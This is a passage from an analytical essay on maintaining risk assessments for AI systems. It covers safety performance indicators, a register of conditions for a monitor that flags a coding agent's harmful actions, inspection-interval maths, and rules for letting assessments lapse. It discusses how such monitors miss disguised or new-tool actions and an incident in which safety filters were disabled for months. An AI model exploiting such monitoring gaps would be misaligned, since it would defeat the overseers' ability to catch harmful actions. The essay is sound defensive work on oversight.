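*Dynamic safety cases* are safety cases that people revise as they learn from the system in use. Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the term in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, using an example from aviation. Work on self-driving vehicles has since produced a more exact way to connect measurements with claims. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines such an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. For example, a false-negative rate of 1% on one camera becomes an indicator only once someone has worked out what rate the vehicle can tolerate and which claim fails above it.

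Some indicators make sense only in aggregate. If the safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident doesn't refute it, so engineers have to look at the rate across the whole fleet. Similarly, one missed action doesn't show that the monitor's miss rate is above 2%.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that the claim is false if the measurement breaks the threshold. The claim may still be false when the measurement stays within the threshold, because an indicator covers only some of the ways a claim can fail. The standard therefore does not accept relying only on lagging indicators, which record harm that has already happened, such as collisions. It also calls for leading indicators, which give warning before harm happens, such as a sensor's failures to detect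 pedestrians.

After a violation, engineers look for the cause and reassess the risk attached to the claim. They may then restrict the system, repair it, or revise the safety case and its indicators. For a vehicle fleet, restrictions range from lowering speeds to taking every vehicle off the road.

To find the affected claims, an assessor follows the links upwards from whatever changed. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm, GSN-IA, that does this. Its inputs are the old system, the new system, a record of the differences, and a map from parts of the system to parts of the safety case. It marks each element of the safety case for revision, re-checking or reuse. The algorithm can't work without the map, and many organisations may not have a good one. *ACCESS* (2024) cites research that found that engineers mostly manage the effects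 of changes by hand, sometimes with no record of what depends on what.

### A worked example from aviation

Denney and Pai (2024), two researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center, give a numerical example in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. An aircraft steers itself along a runway using a camera and a neural network, and one safeguard disengages the network if the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. The safeguard works in 24 of 32 development tests, or 75%.

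After deployment, the operators let the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts, so the aircraft spends less time on the runway. In the next ten taxi operations the safeguard fails four times. Denney and Pai count these failures against the original requirement, even though the operators have relaxed it. The same rule would stop the coding company from improving its miss rate by narrowing its definition of a harmful action.

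They then combine old and new results. If the safeguard worked s times in t tests and y times in n later operations, its estimated success rate is (s + y)/(t + n), which here is (24 + 6)/(32 + 10) = 71%. They also raise the estimated frequency of obscured runway markings from 5% to 6.7%. Together, these changes raise the probability of running off the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 taxi operations, a factor of 1.49. The official risk category remains "low", so someone who looked only at the category would miss this increase.

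The operators then also delay emergency braking, which raises the probability of an accident to 24 per 100,000 taxi operations and breaks the safety target. Even then, there is about a 79% chance that 1,000 taxi operations would pass without an accident. Denney and Pai use the term *practical drift* for this pattern, in which operators relax one safeguard after another while the lack of accidents hides the growing risk.

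The tests and failures are hypothetical, and the software is a preliminary implementation. Two choices in the example would cause problems in practice. It sets a limit of two failures in ten operations, but a safeguard that still worked 75% of the time would exceed that limit in 47% of batches of ten. It also combines the older tests with the ten later operations, which assumes that the success rate has stayed the same, although the operators have just changed the safeguard. The later operations alone give a success rate of 60%. Ten operations are too few for a reliable estimate, but including the older tests probably makes the safeguard look better than it now is.

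### A register for the monitor

A register puts the conditions, indicators and responsibilities in one place. The coding company could have attached this one to its January report.

| Condition | Indicator | Limit | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor behaves as it did in January | Its verdicts on 200 saved actions, repeated daily | More changed verdicts than in repeat runs in January | Monitoring engineer | Restore the January version or re-check the new one |
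| The agent has the same tools | Automatic comparison of its settings with the January list | Any new tool | Platform manager | Block the tool until testers have tried the monitor on it |
| Staff can read every flagged action | Age of the oldest unread flag | One day | Security manager | Slow the agent down |
| Testers know how people disguise harmful actions | Weekly review of incident reports and research | One method missing from the January test | Head of testing | Test the monitor against that method |
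| The January cases represent real harmful actions | Harmful actions that staff find in use | One that resembles no January case | Head of testing | Add similar cases and review the 1% figure |

In March an engineer gives the agent the tool for changing cloud server settings. The automatic comparison shows that the tool is not on the January list, and the platform manager blocks it the same day. The claim that coming actions will resemble the January ones needs revision. The 2% claim depends on that claim, so it needs a re-check. The claim that the software stops every flagged action also needs a re-check, because nobody has tested the software on cloud settings. The January count remains usable.

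The testers then try the monitor on harmful actions that use the new tool and find that it misses 16%. If a share s of the agent's harmful actions goes through the tool, the overall miss rate is

1% × (1 − s) + 16% × s = 1% + 15% × s,

which exceeds 2% once s is above one fifteenth, or about 7%. The company can't observe s without finding the harmful actions that the monitor missed. It would be prudent to keep the tool blocked, or have a person approve each use, until the monitor improves.

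### Keeping the record up to date

A register needs owners who act on it. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York describe two tools from established safety engineering: a hazard log, which tracks the hazards that still need attention, and a risk owner, who decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. They argue that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on the decision to deploy and neglect the rest of the system's life. By comparison, they say, an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and passing tests is only part of the argument for its safety. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the organisation was going to do.

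This criticism matters for keeping an assessment up to date. If a developer's whole argument is that testers found nothing wrong with the finished model, little of it applies to a new model. If the argument also covers how the developer filtered the training data, part of it may still apply. The criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who describe a safety case as a living document, with indicators to track after deployment and updates at intervals or after triggers such as a new jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but find it brief. Their own case study sets out an argument about two hazards but doesn't examine what happens to that argument when the system changes.

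Older industries haven't solved the problem either, so adopting safety cases will not by itself get anyone to maintain them. Kelly and McDermid reported in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that many safety engineers had difficulty keeping safety cases up to date. Denney describes in NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020) a common perception, which he considers unfair, that people get a safety case approved "and then forget about it".

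### Missing, hidden and unannounced changes

The register above would have caught the new tool in March, but not the company's decision in April to fill the agent's practice database with live customer records. The January testers had assumed that the agent's mistakes would damage only practice data, and nobody wrote that down. Assessors can find such assumptions by asking, for each step in the argument, what could make its conclusion false while the evidence stayed true. A broader condition, such as "No change to anything the agent can reach", would have covered the database, but would also have required more re-checks for harmless changes.

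Ratiu and colleagues apply this kind of questioning to their own method and list eleven objections, including that perhaps no set of indicators is sufficient in an open, changing environment. They propose further indicators to test whether the first ones work. Harm that occurs while every lower-level indicator is within its limit shows that a condition is missing, though this warning comes only after somebody has been harmed. New violations that arrive before staff have analysed the old ones show that the organisation can't keep up. The researchers had not yet validated these proposals.

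Other conditions are known but impossible to observe. The company can't list the methods that attackers keep secret, so it monitors published ones instead. A month with few published reports doesn't show that attackers have found nothing. The register should state that such a condition has no direct indicator, so the assessment has to include a safety margin or expire earlier.

A provider's unannounced update is easier to detect. The company can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of updates in its contract, and can check compliance by rerunning saved cases. It needs to store each verdict, because the overall score can change little even when many verdicts change, as happened with GPT-4's medical exam results. With 200 saved cases, an update that altered 12% of verdicts would produce about 24 changes, but one that altered 1% would have a 13% chance of producing none. Some models also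 give varying answers without any update, which is why the register includes a comparison with the changes seen in repeat runs from January.

Saved cases only show whether the monitor has changed. Every day in March, the monitor would have given them the same verdicts as in January, since it was the same monitor and none of the saved actions used the new tool.

### Systems that learn in use

A model that a provider updates stays fixed between updates, but some systems keep adjusting themselves based on the cases they process, so the version that the assessors tested may no longer exist a day later. Suppose the monitor learned from every flag that a programmer dismissed. If programmers in a hurry dismissed correct flags, the monitor would learn to miss more harmful actions without any engineer having changed it.

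The simplest solution is to separate learning from use. The system collects new examples while a fixed version stays in service, and engineers release the retrained version as an update with its own identifier. An assessment can then refer to that version as usual.

If updates are too frequent to assess individually, the assessment can cover the procedure that accepts or rejects them. The claim is then that no update will enter service with a miss rate above 2%, and the evidence must show that the acceptance test can enforce this limit. Suppose the company tests each update on 500 fresh harmful actions and accepts it if it misses ten or fewer. An update with a true miss rate of 3% would pass about 11% of the time. If the company tested ten such updates, the chance that at least one would pass is about 70%. A larger test or a stricter limit would reduce this risk. Reusing the same 500 actions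 would increase it if the system could learn from them, since it could improve on those cases alone.

The formula from the runway example is also unsuitable for a system that learns, because it assumes the success rate stays fixed as new results come in. Each result for such a system needs a date and a record of the system's state at the time, and older results should count for less or not at all.

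A safeguard that doesn't learn can support a narrower claim for longer. If the database software blocks every deletion the agent requests, the agent cannot delete customer records that way, whatever the monitor has learned. That claim still holds only under certain conditions, such as the agent having no other route to the data, but engineers can check them without knowing the monitor's current state.

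## Choosing the date of the next check

A register of conditions helps only with changes that somebody notices. Other changes stay hidden until the next scheduled check, so the date of that check determines how long a company may rely on an assessment that no longer holds. Engineers have long faced the same problem with equipment whose faults appear only on inspection, and their simplest model applies fairly well to risk assessments.

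### Balancing the cost of checks against the harm of waiting

An assessment breaks when one of its validity conditions fails. Let λ be the rate at which this happens, in breaks per month. If λ is constant, an assessment that still holds has probability λ·dt of breaking in the next short time dt, however old it is. The probability that it still holds after t months is then

S(t) = exp(−λt).

If the assessment breaks once every 20 months on average (0.05 breaks a month), it has an 86% chance of still holding after three months, 78% after five months and 55% after a year.

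Suppose the company checks every T months. Each check costs c and finds any break, which the company then repairs. The checks cost c/T a month. If λT is small, the probability of a break between two checks is about λT. The break is about equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 on average, as *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also gives. The assessment is therefore stale for a fraction λT/2 of the time.

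Let h be the expected harm per month while the assessment is stale. This is an average over all breaks, and many of them may do no harm. If one break in four makes the monitor miss more harmful actions, and the extra misses cost $800,000 a month, then h is $200,000. The total monthly cost is about

C(T) = c/T + λhT/2.

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Setting the derivative −c/T² + λh/2 to zero gives the cheapest interval,

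T = √(2c/(λh)).

Suppose that, for the monitor, a check costs $40,000, assessments break at a rate of λ = 0.05 a month, and an undetected break causes h = $200,000 of harm a month. The total cost is lowest when checks are √8 months apart, or about 2.8 months. Checks and expected harm then cost about $14,000 a month each, or $28,000 in total. If assessments break twice as often, the best interval falls to 2 months.

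Because the formula takes a square root, a company that misjudges λ by a factor of two in either direction would still check every two to four months. Checking at either end of that range costs about $30,000 a month, only 6% above the minimum. Checking about every five months, the validity period in the January report, would cost $33,000 a month.

Suppose that monitoring, such as the automatic comparison of the agent's settings, promptly catches three quarters of the breaks. Only the remaining quarter can stay hidden until the next scheduled check, so λ falls to 0.0125 and the interval doubles to about 5.7 months. The scheduled checks and the remaining harm together cost about $14,000 a month. If each break that monitoring catches needs a full check, those checks add $1,500 a month. Before paying for the monitoring, the company saves nearly $13,000 a month, so on these figures that is the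 most it should pay for it.

### When the approximation fails

The formula is an approximation that holds when λT is well below 1. The exact fraction of time for which the assessment is stale is 1 − (1 − exp(−λT))/(λT). At 2.8 months this is 6.7%, compared with 7.1% from the approximation, and the exact best interval is about 3 months. With yearly checks, the exact figure is 25% and the approximation gives 30%. If a check costs more than h/λ, which is $4 million here, every schedule of checks costs more than it saves, and the company should ask whether to run the system at all.

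The break rate may also change over time. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) compares ways to schedule inspections when it does. Kaio and Osaki's own method sets the number of checks per month at √(h·r(t)/(2c)), where r(t) is the current break rate, which gives the same interval as before if the rate is constant. In their main example, equipment becomes more likely to fail as it ages. The best schedule has its first inspection after 123 time units and the next three after gaps of 77, 70 and 67. Three simpler methods, including their own, cost at most 0.5% more than this schedule, and they recommend using whichever is convenient.

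AI systems may show the opposite pattern, with most breaks in the weeks after a release, while users discover what the new version can do. The gaps between checks should then start short and lengthen. If most breaks come from a supplier's quarterly updates, checking the day after each update is better than doing the same number of checks spaced evenly.

Checks can also miss breaks. If each check misses a break with probability b, independently of earlier checks, the average time before someone finds the break rises from T/2 to T/2 + T·b/(1 − b). If a check misses one break in five, this is 0.75T, so the harm term grows by half and the monitor's interval shrinks from 2.8 to 2.3 months. Kaio and Osaki also find that, when inspections are imperfect, the first gap should be longer than the later ones, because there is no fault at the start but there may be one that the inspectors missed after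 a passed inspection.

If a check's results arrive a month after testing starts, each break it finds does another month of harm, which adds λh, or $10,000, to the average monthly cost. This added cost doesn't depend on T, so it hardly changes the best interval, and reducing it takes faster testing rather than more frequent checks.

### Limits on stale time and the example of proof tests

The cost formula requires a price for harm. If people could die, or the worst outcome is too rare and too large to price, a company can instead limit the share of time its assessment may be stale. Safety engineers set similar limits for equipment such as emergency shut-off valves, which may sit idle for years and must then work. A valve can stick without anyone knowing, so operators run proof tests to look for hidden faults.

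HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes its formula from IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. The average probability that the equipment fails when needed is

PFD = λT/2,

where λ is the rate of dangerous hidden failures and T is the time between proof tests. This is the same fraction as in the cost model, but engineers start from the PFD they can accept and work back to T. According to the consultancy Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, the related standard for the process industry, IEC 61511, requires operators to set test schedules through such a calculation. If the coding company accepts a stale assessment for at most 5% of the time, it has to check every 2 × 0.05/0.05 = 2 months.

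HSE restricts this formula to equipment that has to act at most once a year, and no more than twice as often as it is tested. A proof test is meant to find a fault before an emergency occurs. Scheduled checks can't do this for the monitor if the agent attempts 100 harmful actions a month, as in the earlier example. The agent would make about 200 attempts between two checks, and the first could come minutes after the monitor breaks. Scheduled checks can only limit how long the harm continues. To prevent it, the company has to block changes until somebody has tested them.

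A frequent test is also less useful than it looks if it covers only some kinds of failure. In HSE's illustration, a valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year, and the plant shuts down for a full test every four years, which gives a PFD of 0.032. A partial test, in which the operator moves the valve part of the way, can find failures that account for 0.009 of that rate. With a partial test every three months, the PFD is

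0.009 × 0.25/2 + 0.007 × 4/2 ≈ 0.015.

Almost all of this comes from the failures that the partial test can't find. Even hourly partial tests would leave a PFD of 0.014.

The daily run of 200 saved actions is a partial test of the same kind, because it detects only changes in the monitor itself. If those changes account for a fifth of all breaks, catching them immediately lengthens the interval between full checks only from 2.8 to 3.2 months. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists reasons why even a scheduled test may be incomplete. For example, some components can't be tested without destroying them, and others can't be tested while the plant is running. Similarly, testers of AI systems can't let an agent delete real customer records to see whether the monitor flags the deletion.

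### Estimating how often assessments break

The most direct estimate of λ is the number of past breaks divided by the months of operation. Two breaks in 24 months give 0.083 a month. But two is a very small count, and one fewer break would have halved the estimate.

The Norwegian research organisation SINTEF deals with this in a guideline for safety equipment on oil and gas plants. Plants with many identical parts can rely mainly on their own records. With 500 smoke detectors and an assumed rate of one failure per million hours, operators should expect about four failures a year and can soon see whether the assumption was wrong. Where records are thin, SINTEF combines them with the original estimate λ₀. If λ₀ is about as uncertain as it is large, which is SINTEF's default, the formula becomes

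λ = (1 + x)/(1/λ₀ + t),

where x is the number of failures seen in a total operating time t. For the monitor, with λ₀ = 0.05, two breaks in 24 months give 3/44, or about 0.07 a month, and an interval of 2.4 months. No breaks in the same period would give 0.023 a month and an interval of 4.2 months.

SINTEF bases its default on the spread of failure rates in offshore equipment. A company that uses the formula for AI has to justify its own starting value, perhaps using data from similar systems. Five coding agents observed for a year provide 60 months of experience, but only if they face similar changes. If all five use one supplier's model, a single update could invalidate all five assessments, and they would provide much less information than five independent systems.

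If there has been no break, dividing the number of breaks by the months of operation gives a rate of zero, which is too optimistic. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication. Under this rule, if no failure occurs in n trials, and n is more than 30, the upper 95% confidence limit for the probability of failure is about 3/n. If the true probability is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

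For a rate over time, the corresponding limit after t months without a break is 3/t. Twelve months without a break therefore show only that λ is below 0.25 a month, five times the assumed rate. Lowering the limit to 0.05 would take five years without a break. These months count only if checks confirmed that the assessment still held.

The company should not put the upper limit directly into the cost formula. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% bounds, chosen out of caution, can backfire in later decision calculations. With the upper limit of λ = 0.25, the company would check every 1.3 months. SINTEF's method, which combines the same twelve quiet months with the original estimate, gives 3.6 months. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. A company might do this if it estimated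 separate break rates for its model, tools and users.

Calibration laboratories can avoid estimating λ by adjusting the interval after each result. ILAC and OIML, the international bodies for laboratory accreditation and legal metrology, describe several methods in *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007). The simplest is the "staircase", which lengthens the interval after good results and shortens it after bad ones. The 2022 edition still includes it, alongside control charts, which track an instrument's results over time.

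A staircase rule for the monitor might lengthen the interval by a quarter after two comfortable passes and halve it after a failure. The interval should shrink faster than it grows because a pass is weak evidence. If assessments really break at a rate of 0.15 a month, three times the assumed rate, an assessment would still survive a three-month interval 64% of the time. The company would see two passes in a row 41% of the time and then lengthen an interval that was already too long. SINTEF likewise calls changing a test interval a major decision that requires good quantitative and qualitative arguments.

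### What a quiet record says about rare catastrophes

Under the rule of three, rare disasters are very hard to rule out by observation. Strigini (2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a fatality. Human drivers in the United States cause about one fatality per 100 million miles. A car as safe as a human driver would have a 99% chance of completing a million miles without a fatality, and a car ten times as dangerous would have about a 90% chance, so the clean record hardly helps to tell them apart. Strigini cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation that 95% confidence in matching human drivers would take 275 million miles without a fatality, or 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars.

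The coding agent takes a million actions a month. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one action in 100 million is catastrophic, the company would need 300 million actions without a catastrophe. That would take 25 years, during which neither the agent nor its work could change.

A safety claim is easier to support when it covers a shorter period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that nobody can show before certification that an aircraft type will fly safely for its whole service life. Regulators could instead ask for enough confidence that it will fly safely for the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. Those six months of flights would then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

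Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn this idea into a calculation. They start with the probability P that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. P has to come from other evidence, such as inspection of the design. Because they make no assumption about how often a faulty system would fail, they use the failure rate that gives the most pessimistic answer. That rate is low enough that a faulty system could have run without failing so far, but high enough that it could fail soon.

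Suppose P is 90% and the operators want to run the system for five times as long as they already have. In the worst case, a faulty system had a 69% chance of completing the past period without an accident. After that clean record, the probability that the system is faulty falls from 10% to 0.1 × 0.69/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69), or about 7%. A faulty system would have an 84% chance of an accident in the next five periods (1 − 0.69⁵). The overall risk of an accident is therefore about 6%, and the operators can be at least 94% confident of avoiding one.

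The table gives some of Bishop and colleagues' results for 95% confidence.

| Future use, as a multiple of past use | Calendar time this covers if the fleet grows steadily, as a multiple of past time | Initial confidence needed that the system has no dangerous fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 82% |
| 5 | 1.45 | 92% |
| 100 | 9 | 95% |

Past operation provides much of the confidence needed for a short extension but almost none of the confidence needed for a very long one. For a very long extension, operators therefore need nearly as much confidence at the start as they want at the end.

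The middle column shows why growth calls for earlier checks. On the third row's figures, a fleet of constant size that has run safely for a year could run for another five. If new vehicles enter service at a constant rate, the fleet reaches the same multiple of its past use in only about 17 months. An AI product's use may grow faster. If it doubles every two months, the same reasoning gives a period of 2 × log₂(6), or about 5.2 months, however many safe months have passed. A company planning a large expansion can reduce this effect by expanding in stages. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a sudden start of mass production cuts the period covered to 10 months, while a two-stage start keeps it above 15 months.

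These results hold only if neither the system nor its use changes, and the researchers doubt that this is true of consumer self-driving cars, which manufacturers update often. The starting assumption is also hard to defend for a large language model, since almost nobody would claim that one has no dangerous fault. The assumption is more plausible for a simple safeguard around the model, such as the database software that blocks deletions.

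Other research relaxes some of these conditions. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, let assessors start from a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and allow for a few failures. They object to the usual practice of choosing a complete probability distribution for convenience, because when failures are rare the result depends heavily on unjustified assumptions. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate a lower bound on the chance of a given number of further successes after any mix of successes and failures. They stress that the most cautious starting belief for one claim may not be the most cautious for another, so assessors have to redo the calculation if they change the claim.

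Both methods, in their basic form, treat each use of the system as an independent trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if assessors doubt this independence, a failure-free record eventually lowers their confidence as it gets longer, because strongly correlated tests would also produce an unbroken run of successes. For example, a coding agent's record of performing the same routine task a million times is little evidence of how it would perform other tasks.

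Evidence from before a change can still raise confidence in a system after it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that moves to an area with fewer dangerous situations. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, confidence that the vehicle meets its target is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises this to about 90%. Confidence levels off there because the remaining doubt is about how the two areas compare, which more data from the old area can't resolve.

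A talk abstract on the blog Safe Autonomy raises the ethical objection that using accident-free testing to justify further testing exposes other road users to undue risk, and that phased releases of updates have the same problem. It proposes extending operation based on the safety case instead. The objection seems right about the first period, when there is no record to rely on and people outside the company bear part of the risk. Bishop and colleagues' method makes the size of that risk explicit, but whether it is acceptable depends on pre-deployment evidence.

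### Risks that grow steadily

Unlike in the cases so far, we can sometimes estimate when an assessment will stop being valid, because a measured quantity is moving steadily towards a limit. For example, if the monitor's miss rate is 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, it will reach the 2% limit in ten months.

AI capabilities may grow by a constant factor instead. A quantity that starts at x₀ and doubles every D months is x₀·2^(t/D) after t months, so it reaches a limit L after

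t = D·log₂(L/x₀).

Suppose a developer tracks the longest task its agent can reliably complete alone, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The agent can now do four-hour tasks, and the developer's safeguards are adequate for tasks of up to 16 hours. The agent would reach that limit after two doublings, which would take 14 months if the doubling time is seven months, eight months if it is four, and six months if it is three.

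The next check must start earlier than that, because testing and responding take time. If testers need two months and engineers need another month to strengthen the safeguards, the latest starting date is three months before the limit. The last column shows what happens if the testers underestimated the agent and it can already do six-hour tasks.

| Doubling time | Months until the limit | Latest start of the next check | Latest start if the agent is already at 6 hours |
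|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 | Month 11 | Month 6.9 |
| 4 months | 8 | Month 5 | Month 2.7 |
| 3 months | 6 | Month 3 | Month 1.2 |

The doubling time matters more here than λ did in the cost formula, because no square root reduces the effect of an error. If a developer assumed a doubling time of seven months and started its check in month 11, but the true figure was three months, it would find an agent capable of 51-hour tasks that had passed the limit five months earlier. Where the evidence supports several doubling times, the shortest plausible one should set the date, because an unnecessary early check does little harm compared with a late one.

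Real progress is also less smooth than the curve. A developer's most capable agent improves when the developer releases a new model or better supporting software, so a single release could bring a full doubling at once. The calculated date is therefore the latest date for the next check, and each major release should still trigger its own check.

The time left also shrinks from one check to the next. When the agent reaches eight hours, only one doubling remains. If that doubling takes three months, the two months of testing and one month of engineering fill all of that time, so a developer that waits for the test results before starting work on stronger safeguards has no margin for delay.

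## Whether an assessment should lapse if nobody renews it

Suppose June arrives and nobody at the coding company has re-checked the monitor. Perhaps the testers were busy, or the person who kept the calendar has left. The company has no new evidence that the miss rate is above 2%, and none that it is below. It can follow one of three rules:

- The assessment lapses and use stops. The agent goes out of service until someone renews the assessment.
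- The assessment lapses into restricted use. The agent keeps running with less access, for example on copies of the data, with a person approving every command that changes anything.
- The assessment stands until disproved. The company goes on relying on the January report until someone shows that the miss rate is too high.

A re-check that found a miss rate of 4% would end reliance on the report under any of these rules. The rules differ only in what happens if nobody does a re-check. Organisations that never choose a rule usually end up with the last one, because software keeps running until somebody turns it off.

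### Silence and the burden of proof

One argument for a lapse is that a quiet period is not evidence of safety if nobody would have noticed a problem. *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, an article on the French technology site Clubic based on Anthropic's second risk report, gives an example. From May 2025, a setting meant for internal use disabled the filters for biological-weapons content, and the logging of their alerts, on platforms where contractors rate the company's models. The gap lasted eleven months and covered about 133 million exchanges, and an empty alert log during that time was not evidence of safety. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the exchanges, and a manual review of outside conversations that it flagged found no clearly concerning misuse. That review is some evidence that the gap did little harm.

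Silence does count for something when somebody would probably have noticed a problem. At the break rate used earlier, λ = 0.05 a month, an assessment has a 22.1% chance of having broken after five months. Suppose that staff would notice a broken assessment 30% of the time. After five months in which they notice nothing, the chance that it has broken is

0.221 × 0.7 / (0.221 × 0.7 + 0.779) ≈ 17%.

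If they would notice it 90% of the time, the same silence reduces the chance to about 3%. An organisation that lets assessments stand until disproved therefore relies on its ability to notice problems, and should have tested that ability.

An expiry date also moves the burden of proof to whoever wants to keep the system running. If assessments stand until disproved, a critic has to show that the system is unsafe, usually without access to its logs. The operator has the logs but has a reason not to examine them closely or run new tests, because the results could end its permission but couldn't extend it. If permission expires by default, the operator has to test the system again to renew it.

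An expiry date works only if someone other than the applicant judges the case for renewal. If the people who want to continue judge it themselves, the process will reliably produce a document, but perhaps not a serious test. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. External review is compulsory only if the trust requests it, or if a report covers models above a high capability threshold and has significant redactions.

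The burden of proof can also be impossible to meet. For example, the coding company would need 25 years of unchanged operation to rule out very rare catastrophes by observation alone. A fair expiry rule has to state in advance what evidence will be enough for renewal, because otherwise it amounts to a delayed ban.

### Stopped services, routine signatures and scarce assessors

The obvious drawback of a lapse is that it stops safe systems. At the same break rate, nearly four in five systems stopped after five months would still have had a sound assessment. Some users would then turn to riskier tools. For example, programmers who lose a monitored coding agent may paste the company's code into a chatbot that nobody monitors.

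Anthropic makes a similar argument about whole companies. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. Even a short pause can matter commercially. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay substantial because leading US developers are often only a few months apart.

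Supporters of automatic lapse usually reply that the operator knew the date from the start. The coding company could have begun its re-check in April, and if it let June pass, it chose to risk a shutdown. Anthropic's argument is also weaker against a law that applies to every developer, and it hardly applies to a hospital or a bank that uses an AI system without competing to build one. But the reply fails when the operator applied in good time and an outside assessor has a long queue. An automatic lapse then penalises the operator for the assessor's delay and can shut down a system that the assessor has not found fault with.

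The threat of a stop also changes how people treat renewals. If many people depend on a service, almost everyone involved wants the assessment renewed, and renewal can become routine. Suppose assessors approve every renewal without checking whether the assessment still holds. After five months, the chance that it no longer holds is 22%, and signing the renewal doesn't change that. Five months later the chance is 39%, but the date on the cover is only five months old, which makes the assessment more misleading than one that has openly expired.

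Anthropic has reported a milder version of this problem. Its first policy required evaluations every three months. According to the changelog in the current policy, this forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. Anthropic gave this explanation while relaxing its own rule, so it had an interest in justifying the change, but the problem is plausible for any team with a fixed number of testers.

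An organisation can detect routine signatures by counting failed renewals. If assessments break at a rate of λ = 0.05 a month and honest checks every five months find every break, about 22% of renewals should fail, and the probability of twenty passes in a row is below 1%. A long run of passes would mean either that assessments break much less often than the organisation assumed or that the checks don't work, and the organisation should find out which.

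Expiry dates may take assessors away from larger risks. Suppose a team is responsible for 20 systems whose assessments all lapse every six months. It would need to do 40 re-checks a year, but it has the capacity for only 12. Expiry dates would also put a low-risk system due next week ahead of a dangerous one due months later.

If a team has more re-checks than it can do, longer validity periods for low-risk systems can solve the problem. Suppose an organisation has 20 systems and re-checks each one every six months, which takes 40 re-checks a year. If only the four most dangerous systems keep the six-month period and assessments of the other 16 last four years, the first group needs eight re-checks a year and the second needs four, for a total of 12. An organisation should calculate this total before it sets expiry dates. If the dangerous systems alone need more re-checks than the team can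 do, the organisation needs more assessors or fewer dangerous systems.

### The break-even rule

The right rule for a particular system depends on what is at stake. Let p be the chance that the assessment no longer holds, and assume for now that the system is then unsafe. Let B be the benefit lost each month by stopping a safe system, and H the net harm each month of running an unsafe one, after subtracting whatever benefit it still provides. Running the system is worth

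(1 − p)·B − p·H

a month on average, and stopping it is worth nothing. Running is therefore worse than stopping when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which means when

p > B/(B + H).

If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 10%. With a constant break rate λ and no news since the last check, p reaches the threshold after

t = ln(1 + B/H)/λ

months. At λ = 0.05, this is about 2.1 months when H = 9B.

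| Net harm of running an unsafe system, compared with the benefit of a safe one | Stop when p exceeds | Months until then, at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 13.9 |
| 4 times | 20% | 4.5 |
| 9 times | 10% | 2.1 |
| 99 times | 1% | 0.2 (about six days) |

An error in λ, the rate at which assessments break, affects the stopping date more than the cheapest interval between checks, because only the formula for the interval takes a square root. If assessments break half as often as the company thinks, the stopping date should be twice as far away.

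The result also depends heavily on what counts as a break. If p is the chance that the assessment has broken, and only one broken assessment in four conceals a harmful change, the chance of an unsafe system is p/4. That chance reaches 10% after 10.2 months, when p reaches 40%. A company that mistook p for the chance of an unsafe system would stop about eight months too early.

The benefit and the harm often fall on different people. The coding company benefits from its agent, while its customers suffer if the agent deletes their records. If the company counts only its own losses, it will underestimate H and set the stopping date too late. That is a reason for someone outside the company to set the date, or at least review the estimates behind it.

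The formula can also separate the date when a check is due from the date when use should stop. Suppose the agent now works on live customer records. It is worth $100,000 a month if safe and does $900,000 a month of net harm if unsafe, so an undetected break costs $1 million a month compared with safe operation. If a check costs $40,000, the formula from the previous section gives a best interval of

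√(2 × 40,000/(0.05 × 1,000,000)) ≈ 1.3 months.

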